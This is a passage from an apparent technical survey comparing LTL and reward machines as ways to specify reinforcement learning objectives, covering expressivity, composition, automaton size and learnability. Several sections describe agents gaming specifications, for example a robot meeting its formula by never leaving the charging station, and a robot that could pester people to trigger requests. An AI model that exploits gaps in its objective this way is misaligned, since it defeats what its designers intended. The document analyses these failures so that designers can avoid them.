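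A reward machine needs only two working states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every step. If the robot does not report while the machine is in "even", the machine gives a reward of −1 and stops. A designer who prefers LTL can have the labelling function supply a proposition `even`, and then write `always (even implies report)`. This formula is short and clear, but the labelling function now has to keep track of which steps are even, and someone who reads only the formula will not see that.

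Neither language can express an objective that requires counting without an upper limit. Suppose a robot watches people enter a meeting room and, once the meeting starts, must bring exactly one cup of coffee for each of them. A reward machine with ten states cannot reward this task correctly for every number of people. There are eleven counts from 0 to 10, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same state, and from then on it rewards the same deliveries after either one. If those counts are 4 and 7, a machine that rewards four cups for four people will also reward four cups for seven. The same argument applies to a machine of any fixed size, and to LTL, because every LTL formula translates into a finite automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge the limit and give the example of counting how many times an agent has reached a state.

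Real rooms, however, have a limited capacity. If the room holds eight people, a machine can use nine states for the counts from 0 to 8 and eight more for the cups still to bring. These 17 states are enough, but they are nearly identical, which makes their diagram tedious to check. For a hall with 200 seats, the same design has 401 states.

### Whether reward machines are weaker than LTL

Published comparisons appear to contradict one another. Shao calls reward machines equivalent to regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in finite strings, and less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes reward machines as able to express everything that regular expressions and LTL over finite traces can. Subramani and colleagues find that reward machines and LTL can each express some objectives that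 the other cannot.

These claims concern different kinds of trace. On finite traces, a reward machine can recognise everything that an LTLf formula can, as well as conditions that LTLf cannot express, such as reporting at every even step. On endless traces, no finite history settles whether a formula like `always eventually office` is true, because whatever the robot has done so far, it might still return to the office infinitely often or never again. A reward machine gives its rewards after finite histories and cannot reward the trace as a whole, so Shao is right about objectives of this kind.

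LTL's advantage over reward machines on endless traces comes from its rule for judging them. Büchi automata are also finite machines, but their acceptance rule lets them recognise every condition LTL can state, as well as some it cannot, such as reporting at every even step. Reward machines add graded rewards, which LTL and Büchi automata lack, so no language is strongest overall when they are compared by rankings. For tasks that end, as most robot errands do, reward machines are not weaker than LTL.

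### Goals that suit neither language

LTL and reward machines both give each whole run a score, and the value of a policy is the average score over its possible runs. For LTL the score is 1 or 0, and for a reward machine it is the discounted sum of rewards. Neither language can express a ranking of policies that requires some other way of valuing them.

One example is a threshold on probability. Suppose the coffee has to arrive with probability at least 0.5, and a higher probability is no better. Policies that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 should tie, and both should beat one that succeeds with probability 0.4. If successful runs score x and failed runs score y, a policy that succeeds with probability q has value y + q(x − y). The values at 0.6 and 0.9 are equal only if x = y, but then the policy at 0.4 ties with them too. Subramani and colleagues prove the general result. Some relatives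 of LTL put the threshold in the formula itself. In the probabilistic temporal logics that Shao mentions, a designer can require that a system reach a failure state with probability at most 0.1.

Lexical priorities are harder to accommodate. A designer might want a robot's speed to matter only between policies that are equally safe. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking from a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. A lexical rule does not, except in trivial cases. Suppose a weighted sum counts one broken vase as much as 1,000 minutes of delay. A policy that saves one minute but adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a breakage then ranks higher, because the added risk counts as only half a minute of delay. Giving breakages a larger weight makes such exceptions smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

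Subramani and colleagues show that some lexical rankings cannot come from any rule that gives each policy a single number. A more elaborate machine therefore does not help, because a probability and an expected return are both single numbers. For a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on safety does reproduce the lexical order, but the designer has to know the smallest difference in safety between any two of them. Skalse and Abate also show that, apart from trivial cases, no single Markov reward can express either of two related goals: doing as well as possible on the worst of several measures, or maximising one measure while keeping another above a limit.

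Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion by comparing a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but many people would take the reliable 5. Economists model this with a utility function in which each additional unit adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount earned, the reliable policy has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

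If the whole amount arrives in a single payment, the designer can write the utility on the arrow instead of the amount. When earnings accumulate over many steps, the value of the next unit depends on how much the agent already has, and Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express this. A reward machine can track the running total only up to some limit, using a separate state for each level. An LTL formula can state a target, such as "earn at least 5". Here it would favour the reliable policy, but it would rank a guaranteed 5 and a guaranteed 50 equally.

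The last group of goals that Skalse and Abate consider are modal goals, which are about what an agent could do. One example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express these goals. Languages that evaluate individual traces have the same limitation, because a trace records only what happened. If a robot walks through a door and never turns back, its trace is the same whether the door stayed open or locked behind it.

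A designer could have the labelling function use a map to check whether a way back exists, and then write `always can_return`. The formula is easy to read, but most of the objective's meaning is in the program that computes `can_return`. Shao describes another option, computation tree logic, which treats time as a tree of possible futures and has the quantifiers "on every path" and "on some path". In that logic the goal is "on every path, always: on some path, eventually start". The reader has to keep track of which quantifier applies to which part, and know that the paths include choices the agent could make but does not.

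### The argument that some of these goals are unreasonable

In 2004 Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues defended the related view in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising such a reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that some objectives need several separate rewards.

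Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that the goals it leaves out are ones that a rational person would not have. Subramani and colleagues examine this argument using a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that only finitely many runs are possible, and that someone can compare any two lotteries over those runs consistently. Their preferences maximise an expected score if and only if they also satisfy two axioms:

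- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse than B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option.

A lexical priority violates continuity. Let A be a fast delivery, B a slow delivery, and C a broken vase. If safety has absolute priority, B is better than any lottery between A and C that could result in C, so the designer would accept an hour's delay to avoid a one in a trillion chance of breaking a vase. Few people would make that trade, which suggests that someone who asks for absolute priority often means a very large weight. But some people do intend certain rules, such as legal duties, to hold without exception.

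A probability threshold violates independence. Suppose one robot delivers coffee 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. The designer requires at least 50 per cent, and so prefers the first. Now suppose a colleague tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, brings the coffee instead of the robot. The chances of getting coffee rise to 80 and 70 per cent. Both meet the threshold, so the designer no longer has a preference, although the coin toss has nothing to do with which robot is better. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such goals are reasonable. In practice, a designer who sets a threshold often means "good enough, now consider the cost", and can state the cost separately.

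Objectives written in LTL or as reward machines satisfy the axioms, because both languages produce expected scores. Even `always safe` satisfies them, although its score jumps from 1 to 0. The continuity axiom is about lotteries over complete runs, and an even lottery between staying safe forever and leaving at once gives the formula a probability of 0.5. The jump occurs because a policy with a small e takes a new risk at every step. The argument doesn't cover goals about what an agent could do, since it assumes that only the runs themselves matter.

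Getting from a score for each run to a Markov reward requires additional axioms about preferences over time. According to Subramani and colleagues, three teams, including Bowling, Martin and colleagues in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), have supplied slightly different sets. All three obtain a Markov reward with a discount factor that can vary from one transition to another. These axioms can exclude reasonable objectives, such as wanting the coffee before the office visit. If the state holds only the robot's position, no such reward can express the coffee errand, so the errand must violate at least one of the additional axioms. Adding memory to the state makes the errand expressible.

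### Extensions and what they cost the reader

Designers can extend LTL or reward machines to express more objectives, but each extension gives readers more to keep track of. Extending the language does not settle whether agents can learn the resulting objectives.

Signal temporal logic adds a robustness score, which measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. According to Subramani and colleagues, the logic is equivalent to LTL when states and time are discrete, but the score can rank policies that a true-or-false formula would rate equally. The score depends only on the worst moment, however, so a robot that comes too close to one vase scores the same as one that comes equally close to ten.

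Averaging the scores can also change the objective in a way that even a reader who understands the formula perfectly could miss. Suppose one policy scores 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth, while another always scores 0.03. The first policy has the higher average, 0.04, although it violates the formula in one run out of ten and the second never does.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. Each counter holds a whole number, and the machine can raise it, lower it and test whether it is zero. In the paper's example, an agent must observe the letter A some number of times, then B, and then C as many times as it observed A. The meeting-room task has the same pattern, so a machine with one counter and two working states can replace the one with 17.

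Bester and colleagues describe their machines as intuitive to specify with the help of large language models and significantly simpler than the alternatives. The diagrams do have fewer states, but each arrow's label contains a zero test and a change for every counter, in addition to the condition and reward of a simple reward machine. When Bester and colleagues explain their example, they mistakenly say that an arrow gives a reward of 1, although its label has a reward of 0. A single mistake is weak evidence, but it is the kind to expect when labels contain more information.

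Counters also make checking harder. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no software can decide, for every such machine, whether any trace earns a reward. For an ordinary reward machine, software can decide this by following the arrows from the starting state. Bester and colleagues avoid the problem in training by limiting the length of a run, which also limits how high the counters can go. An ordinary reward machine with enough states could then give the same rewards, so the counters make the diagram smaller but don't let it express any new objectives.

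A search found no extensions published in 2026, but two papers from 2025 describe other additions. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent item. The stack suits nested tasks, such as opening a series of doors and closing them in reverse order. To follow a run, a reader has to keep track of the stack as well as the current state. Software can check whether one ordinary reward machine rewards every trace that another does, but no program can do this for every pair of pushdown reward machines. The paper includes proofs about expressivity and memory use and reports training experiments, but these don't show how well people can read the machines.

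*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) deals with noisy rewards. In its example, a miner who brings gold to market earns 1 and one who brings platinum earns 1.1. An ordinary reward machine can output only these exact numbers, so it cannot represent rewards that vary randomly around them. A stochastic machine has a probability distribution on each arrow instead. This helps to describe measured rewards, but it doesn't change which policies a designer can rank above others, because a noisy reward that averages 1 adds as much to the expected return as a reward of exactly 1.

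## Formal results on combining specifications

*Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) notes that specifications typically contain many temporal properties, so designers need to write the parts separately and then combine them. Watanabe and colleagues list the flexibility to compose specifications as one benefit of formal languages, and Toro Icarte and colleagues present reward machines as a flexible way to compose reward functions.

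"Composing" specifications can mean three things. A designer can join formulas, software can build the product of the state machines that track them, and an agent can combine behaviours it learned for the parts. Joining formulas is easy, but the machine for the joined formula can be very large, and combining good behaviours for the parts may produce a poor behaviour for the whole.

### Joining formulas and multiplying machines

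A designer can add a requirement to a formula with "and", or an alternative with "or", without changing the rest. LTL has no operator for "then", so the designer has to nest the later task inside the earlier one, as in `eventually (coffee and eventually office)`. If the earlier task is itself a long formula, the designer has to find every place where it can finish. On an endless trace, `always (not decoration)` never finishes, so nothing can come after it.

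With reward machines, "then" is the easy case because the designer only has to redirect the arrows that end one machine to the starting state of the next. "And" requires a new machine, called the product. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) define it for finite automata in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*. Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each automaton. At every step, each state in the pair changes as it would in its own automaton, and the product accepts when both states are accepting. For "or", the product accepts when at least one state is accepting.

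Suppose one automaton records whether the robot has fetched the coffee and another records whether it has collected the mail. Each has two states, so their product has four: neither item, coffee only, mail only, and both. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine for delivering coffee and mail to the office has these four states, plus a terminal state for the delivery.

This product does not work for infinite traces. A robot that must keep returning to two offices is never in both at once, so an automaton that required both visits at the same moment would reject every patrol. Manganaris and colleagues show a three-state automaton that waits for a visit to one office, then for a visit to the other, and then counts a completed round. A trace satisfies the formula if it completes infinitely many rounds.

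### Ten places in any order

A robot that must visit ten places in any order has the objective

`eventually p1 and eventually p2 and … and eventually p10`

Each additional place to visit adds one short clause to the specification. The automaton for a single clause has two states, "not yet" and "visited", so the product of ten such automata has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

Software can often shrink a product by merging states that accept the same continuations, but it cannot merge any two of these 1,024 states. If two runs have visited different sets of places, one of them has visited some place p that the other has not. If both runs then visit every place except p, only the run that had already visited p completes the task, so the two runs must have been in different states. In general, every deterministic automaton for visiting n places in any order needs at least 2ⁿ states.

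Small changes to the task have a large effect on the number of states a deterministic automaton needs. The table gives the number needed for a single tour and a number that is sufficient for an endless patrol.

| Places | Once each, in a fixed order | Once each, in any order | Again and again, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

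Visiting places in a fixed order takes few states because the automaton only has to track how far the robot has got. Patrolling them forever also takes few states, because the automaton can check for the places one at a time. It can ignore a visit to one place while waiting for another, since the robot has to keep returning to every place.

A person can easily check the ten clauses, but a diagram of the machine would have 5,120 arrows, even if the robot reaches only one place at a time and the diagram omits the loops from a state to itself. The number of cases the agent has to handle also grows with the machine. On a grid of 100 squares, a policy that depends on both the robot's position and the machine's state has to cover 102,400 combinations.

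*FORM* (2025) considers the task of visiting all the yellow checkpoints and then any blue one. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate path for each order in which the agent could visit the yellow checkpoints. *FORM* proposes reward machines that use first-order logic, which can express "all yellow checkpoints" without naming each one. These machines are shorter to read, but something still has to record which checkpoints the agent has visited.

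Verifying a finished system can avoid the growth in automaton size, because all of the system's runs satisfy `φ and ψ` exactly when all of them satisfy φ and all of them satisfy ψ. An engineer can therefore verify the ten-place robot with ten separate checks, each using an automaton with two states. The large automaton becomes a problem when software has to find a behaviour that satisfies all the clauses together.

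### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Some formulas produce even larger automata. For an LTLf formula of length n, the smallest deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in size, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for LTL on infinite traces.

To see how a short formula can demand so much memory, imagine a robot at a door that sees badges, each with n lights that are on or off. At the end of the day someone shows it a badge and asks a question: has this pattern come past before? The trace counts as a success if it has. With `iff` for "if and only if", the formula is

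`eventually (badge and (light1 iff eventually (question and light1)) and … and (lightn iff eventually (question and lightn)))`

The formula grows in proportion to n, but the automaton must remember exactly which patterns it has seen until the question comes. Five lights have 32 patterns, which can form 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different sets, and each set needs its own state.

Designers seldom seem to write formulas like this. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, cite evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur in practice, and their own experiments support this. They also built automata that read traces backwards, whose size is at most singly exponential. These were often about as large as the forward automata, or larger. If the forward automata had been close to their doubly exponential limit, they would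 have been far larger than the backward ones.

That doesn't mean the automata are small, since the ten-place task is still singly exponential. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* tested translation programs on random conjunctions of 20 small formulas from the literature. Programs that could not build the automaton within 120 seconds ran out of memory when given more time. Random conjunctions may be harder or easier than what designers write, so these results don't show how often translation would fail in practice.

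*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) notes that multiplying two existing automata takes polynomial time in their size, whereas translating a formula can take doubly exponential time. Repeated multiplication can still produce very large automata, and in the ten-place task every new clause doubles the size. Translation programs therefore minimise the automaton after each step. Li and colleagues also discard, before multiplying, every state from which the agent can no longer guarantee success. Their program solved some problems that other programs could not.

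Automata are much harder to minimise for endless traces than for finite ones. Weinhuber and colleagues avoid this problem by translating LTL into a logic called LTLf+, which makes statements about the finite beginnings of an endless trace. `Always eventually office` becomes "infinitely many beginnings of the trace end in the office". Software can then use finite automata, which can be minimised efficiently. Before this step, however, the method rewrites the formula into a standard form with a separate case for each combination of things that might happen forever. This form can be exponentially longer, so a designer would still want to read the original formula.

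### Combining learned behaviours

The coffee-and-mail machine has five arrows between different states. An agent can learn one behaviour for each arrow, such as "get the coffee before the mail", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this method can settle on a suboptimal policy even with unlimited experience, because each behaviour is trained to follow its arrow as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next.

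Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the robot and 6 from the office. The coffee behaviour goes to the nearer machine, so the errand takes 15 steps instead of 11, even though both behaviours are the best possible for their own part and the reward machine is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a method that learns a single policy over all combinations of position and reward machine state. They prove that its tabular form, which stores a separate value for each combination and action, converges to the best policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every combination. The drawback is that the agent has to learn over all these combinations.

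Combining tasks with "and" is even harder, because there is no general way to merge their policies. If the coffee policy sends the robot left at a crossing and the mail policy sends it right, the robot cannot follow both, and alternating between them may keep it at the crossing forever.

Agents with identical objectives can still conflict. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot and a person who take turns placing and removing blocks on a three-by-three board. If both want to fill a diagonal, the conjunction of their goals is no harder to satisfy than either goal alone, but they can block each other forever if each insists on a different diagonal. In the proposed method, the robot adapts to what the person is doing and asks for cooperation only when adapting is not enough.

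### What a conjunction hides

A person can read a conjunction one clause at a time to learn what a successful run must contain, but not whether such a run is possible. Suppose a robot's battery lasts 20 steps, and delivering the coffee and delivering the mail take 12 steps each, or 24 together. The robot can do either task but not both. A reader can't see this conflict in the formula `eventually coffee_delivered and eventually mail_delivered`, because the conflict arises from the battery and the building, which the formula does not mention.

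Li and colleagues prove that if an agent cannot guarantee one clause, it cannot guarantee the conjunction. The battery example shows that an agent may be unable to guarantee the conjunction even when it can guarantee each clause separately. If one clause is impossible, every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the whole formula. All policies then tie, including those that break every decoration, even if `always (not decoration)` is one of the clauses.

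Similarly, the probabilities of satisfying individual requirements don't determine the probability of satisfying them all. Suppose a policy satisfies each of two requirements with probability 0.9. It satisfies both with probability 0.9 if the failures always coincide, 0.81 if they are independent, and 0.8 if they never coincide. In general, for probabilities p and q, the joint probability is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q). *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this rule, the Fréchet inequality, to bound a team's chance of completing a task from the chances of completing its component machines. With ten requirements at 0.9 each, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

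These limits apply only when a single policy achieves all the individual probabilities. If one policy delivers the coffee with probability 0.9 and another delivers the mail with probability 0.9, there may be no policy that ever delivers both, as in the battery example.

A clause can also be true for a trivial reason. For example, `always (request implies eventually delivery)` requires a delivery after every request, so if nobody ever makes a request, the clause is true whatever the robot does. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) stresses that it often depends on the system, so inspecting the formula alone will not reveal it. The danger is greater when the agent can influence the condition, because a robot could then satisfy the clause by staying where nobody can ask it for anything.

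### Finding conflicts and settling them

A satisfiability check tests whether any trace could make the formula true. It finds contradictions such as `always (not office) and eventually office`, but not the battery conflict, because some imaginable trace contains both deliveries. Finding that conflict requires a realisability check, which tests whether the agent can guarantee the formula in a model of its surroundings. This check will also miss the conflict if the model omits the battery. Neither check changes the formula or its meaning.

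Vacuity checks look for clauses that are true for trivial reasons. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that a system may still not meet the intended requirement when a model checker reports success. A simple check tests, for each condition, whether the system's runs satisfy the formula "this condition never happens". According to a theorem quoted in *LASA* (2025), a full check takes at most about as long as ordinary model checking multiplied by the length of the formula. A designer who gets a warning should be careful about adding `eventually request` to the objective. The warning concerns the tests, but the added clause would make getting a request one of the robot's goals, and the robot might then pester people until someone asks for coffee.

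When clauses really conflict, the designer can rank them by strict priority. The list stays readable, but every clause after the first acquires an unwritten condition. If coffee ranks first, "deliver the mail" means "deliver the mail if this does not reduce the chance of coffee at all". Watanabe and colleagues avoid a fixed ranking in a setting where the robot must complete its task but can trade its user's preferences against its own running costs. Their software computes the Pareto front, the set of options in which neither measure can improve without making the other worse. Someone then has to choose from that set, so the specification alone no longer determines what the robot will do.

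Another approach is to satisfy as much as possible. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, imagine a robot with five goals of equal value, one for visiting each of five rooms. One path certainly leads to Room 1. On the other path, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. Cao and colleagues define three rules for choosing:

- Max-guarantee counts only goals that the robot can promise in advance. It chooses Room 1, because the other path guarantees no particular room.
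- Max-observation counts the goals achieved in each run and maximises the worst total. It chooses the other path, which always yields two rooms.
- Incremental max-observation also improves the promise during the run. If the robot has reached Room 2 and finds that it can get to both Rooms 4 and 5, it goes there instead of to Room 3, and visits three rooms in all.

Cao and colleagues prove that the max-guarantee and max-observation problems have the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTLf synthesis. The specifications are harder to interpret, however, because all three rules use the same five formulas, so someone who reads only the formulas cannot predict whether the robot will visit Room 1. Each clause also becomes desirable rather than required.

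If the clauses have different weights, several minor ones can together outweigh a major one. Suppose "break nothing" has weight 1 and the coffee and mail deliveries have weight 0.6 each. If the robot can't reach the office without breaking a vase, it scores 1.2 for making both deliveries and 1 for staying where it is. A designer who sees "break nothing" listed first with the largest weight could easily expect the robot to stay.

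The simplest way to combine two reward machines is to run them side by side and add their rewards. For any one policy, the expected returns also add, but the sum does not express the requirement that both tasks be completed. Suppose each machine gives 1 for its own delivery, with no discounting. One policy makes both deliveries half the time and neither otherwise, while another always makes exactly one. Both have an expected total of 1, although the second never completes both deliveries. To reward only completing both, the designer needs a product machine that withholds the reward until both deliveries are made.

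Adding the two machines' rewards together also puts them on a common scale, which their designers may not have intended. Suppose a patrol machine gives 1 for each circuit and the coffee machine gives 1 for a single delivery, after which the task ends. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that completes a circuit every 20 steps can expect a discounted return of about 4.5 from patrolling. If the end of the coffee task also ends the patrol, the best policy is never to deliver the coffee. If the patrol continues, the robot will deliver the coffee whenever the detour loses less patrol reward than the delivery adds. Neither diagram shows whether the designer meant the delivery to end the patrol, because the question arises only when the two machines run together.

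## Results from training agents on written specifications

A robot trained on the formula `eventually office` may fail to reach the office even when it can, though someone reading the formula would expect it to get there. Training usually involves translating the formula into rewards, giving the robot a limited number of attempts, and using detectors to determine when it is in the office. Each of these can make the robot's behaviour differ from what the reader expects. Manganaris and colleagues write that formal methods promise "strict conformance to intended behaviors" from learned robot policies. Proofs and training experiments show how far this is true.

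### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can reliably learn to satisfy from experience. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

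Yang and colleagues prove that a formula meets this standard if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. Two steps are enough for `office and next office`, but no fixed number is enough for `eventually office`, `always (not decoration)` or any of the formulas for the coffee errand.

The proof uses pairs of environments that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two doors, and each attempt to open either one has a one in a million chance of succeeding. One door leads to the office and the other to a staircase, where the robot falls and cannot get up. If the robot keeps trying the office door, it satisfies `eventually office` with probability 1, but if it keeps trying the staircase door, the probability is 0.

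The chance that neither door opens in 100,000 attempts is (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The robot must then guess which door is fatal. Yang and colleagues show that an algorithm needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples, where p is the chance of the rare transition and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If δ is 10 per cent, this is about 1.6 million attempts at these doors, or 1.6 billion if the doors open once in a billion attempts. The robot does not know p, so no number of attempts guarantees a good policy.

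A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has to reach the office within 100 steps, it succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001 even when it chooses the right door. Choosing the wrong door then lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.0001, so both policies fall within any ordinary tolerance. But deadlines are awkward to write in LTL. "Stay in the office for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 clauses, the last of which has 99 "next" operators. A language with time intervals, such as signal temporal logic, can state it in one short clause.

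Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms in an environment like the one with two doors. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. With enough samples the algorithms almost always found a near-optimal policy, but the number they needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether training has gone on long enough.

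The theorem's standard is success in every possible environment, which is more than many designers need. If an engineer knows that every possible transition at the doors has a probability of at least 0.001, the minimum falls to about 1,600 attempts. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm from 2014 that gives a guarantee when the user supplies such a lower limit. Engineers can often supply one for a machine they built, but less easily for a street. Yang and colleagues also cite an algorithm that reports the tolerance it reached within a time limit, though in the worst case that tolerance is 1, which provides no guarantee.

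### Translating a formula into rewards

Most learning algorithms maximise rewards, so researchers usually translate the formula into rewards first. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied translations that can use the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that no such translation into discounted rewards can ensure that every policy that is best for the rewards is also best for the formula, even for `eventually office`. Adding more states to the reward machine does not help, and neither does letting the reward depend on the whole history.

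Suppose a reward machine gives a robot a reward of 1 for reaching the office, and the robot can take one of two routes. The fast route gets it there in one step with probability 0.9, but otherwise leaves it stuck forever. The slow route goes through a door that opens with a small probability at each step, so the robot is certain to get through eventually. The slow route is more likely to satisfy a formula that requires the robot to eventually reach the office, but the fast route can have a higher expected reward if later rewards are discounted.

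| Discount factor | Chance that the slow door opens at each step | Expected return, fast route | Expected return, slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising the discount factor corrects the choice for one door, but for any discount factor below 1, a slow enough door makes the robot choose the fast route again.

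Reward machines have the same problem when designers write them directly. A reader may take the reward machine for the coffee task to mean "deliver the coffee", but the best policy accepts a one in ten chance of never delivering it to save time. Better training would not help, because the agent is already maximising the reward correctly. The usual definition of a reward machine leaves out the discount factor, so the reader cannot see this trade-off in the diagram.

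Averaging rewards over an endless run avoids this failure. Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the office has the same best policies as `eventually office`, and a similar machine works for `always (not decoration)`. However, Yang and colleagues note that algorithms for average rewards have no learning guarantees either without further assumptions about the environment.

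Average rewards also fail for `always eventually office`. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in the office. One policy settles in the office for good with probability 0.9 and is otherwise locked out, for an average of 0.9. Another is certain to visit the office once every 100 steps forever, for an average of 0.01. The first policy earns more reward, although the second is more likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only the labels fails this way in some environment. They leave open whether a machine designed around the states of a particular environment could succeed.

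Published translations have also contained errors. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early translation in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it five years later. Later methods add adjustable settings, and the best policy under these methods is guaranteed to match the formula's only as the settings approach a limit they can never reach. Shao objects that it is unclear how to choose the settings in practice. Two agents trained on the same formula may therefore behave differently because of settings that aren't in the formula.

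### Discounting inside the formula

Another response is to change what the formula means so that an agent can learn it. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) studied a logic that keeps the syntax of LTL but gives each trace a value between 0 and 1. Every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. If `office` first becomes true at step n, `eventually office` has the value λⁿ. If the robot first breaks a decoration at step n, `always (not decoration)` has the value 1 − λⁿ, or 1 if the robot never breaks one. Two formulas joined by "and" have the smaller of their two values.

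Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, everything after about the first 460 steps can change the value of any formula by at most 0.01, so an algorithm can ignore it.

The new meaning can reverse a reader's judgement of two runs. The table uses λ = 0.99 and the formula `eventually office and always (not decoration)`.

| Run | `eventually office` | `always (not decoration)` | Whole formula | Ordinary LTL |
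|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks nothing, reaches the office at step 100 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | true |
| Breaks a decoration at step 50, reaches the office at step 60 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.39 | false |

An agent that maximises the discounted value prefers to break the decoration. A reader who knows ordinary LTL would expect the opposite, and the operators look the same apart from a subscript λ.

Discounted LTL also gives agents an objective to optimize when a formula contradicts itself. Alur and colleagues use the example `always p and eventually (not p)`, which is false of every trace in ordinary LTL. With discounting, an agent can earn partial value by keeping p true for a while and then making it false. At λ = 0.99 the best time to switch is after 69 steps, for a value of about 0.5, and at λ = 0.999 it is after about 693 steps. A designer who wrote such a formula by mistake would see the agent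 steadily improve during training and then do something the designer never asked for.

If all the operators in a formula share one discount factor, software can translate it into a reward machine whose discounted return exactly equals the formula's value. This solves the translation problem only for the discounted meaning. The machine is harder to read than the one for the coffee errand. To evaluate "or", it must track which of the two parts is ahead and by how much, so many of its states stand for numerical differences instead of stages of the task. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

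### Satisfying the formula and nothing more

Perfect training on a correctly translated formula can still produce behaviour that nobody wants. Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to recharge regularly and avoid collisions, and writes

`always eventually charging and always (not collision)`

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies this formula, since it is always charging and cannot drive into anything. If every trip carries some risk of a collision, staying put is also the best policy, because it succeeds with probability 1 and a robot that keeps making trips does not. The designer assumed the robot would make deliveries, but the formula does not require any.

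Automatic checks for vacuous satisfaction miss this problem because the robot does charge repeatedly, so no clause is trivially true. A satisfiability check misses it too. Someone has to think about which behaviours the formula permits and notice that one is useless.

Adding `always eventually delivery` makes the robot leave its station. The formula still permits one delivery a year, since LTL sets no time limit on "eventually". A designer can add more requirements, but each one makes the formula longer, and a trained agent may find a gap that the designer has not considered. Numerical reward functions also have gaps, but with a formula, once the robot's behaviour has revealed the gap, the designer can see which requirement is missing and add it as a separate clause.

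### Violation rates by type of formula

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) used *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark with 19 environment variants, to measure how often trained agents satisfy LTL formulas. In one group of environments, an agent moves on a grid of letters. In another, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones, and in a third, a robot arm has to reach some coloured regions and avoid others. They compared five methods that train a single agent to follow many formulas. They trained each method five times and tested each trained agent on 100 runs.

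In the coloured zones, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on finite tasks like those in training, such as visiting zones in order while avoiding others. LTL2Action succeeded in 58 per cent, and the other three methods in 84 to 92 per cent.

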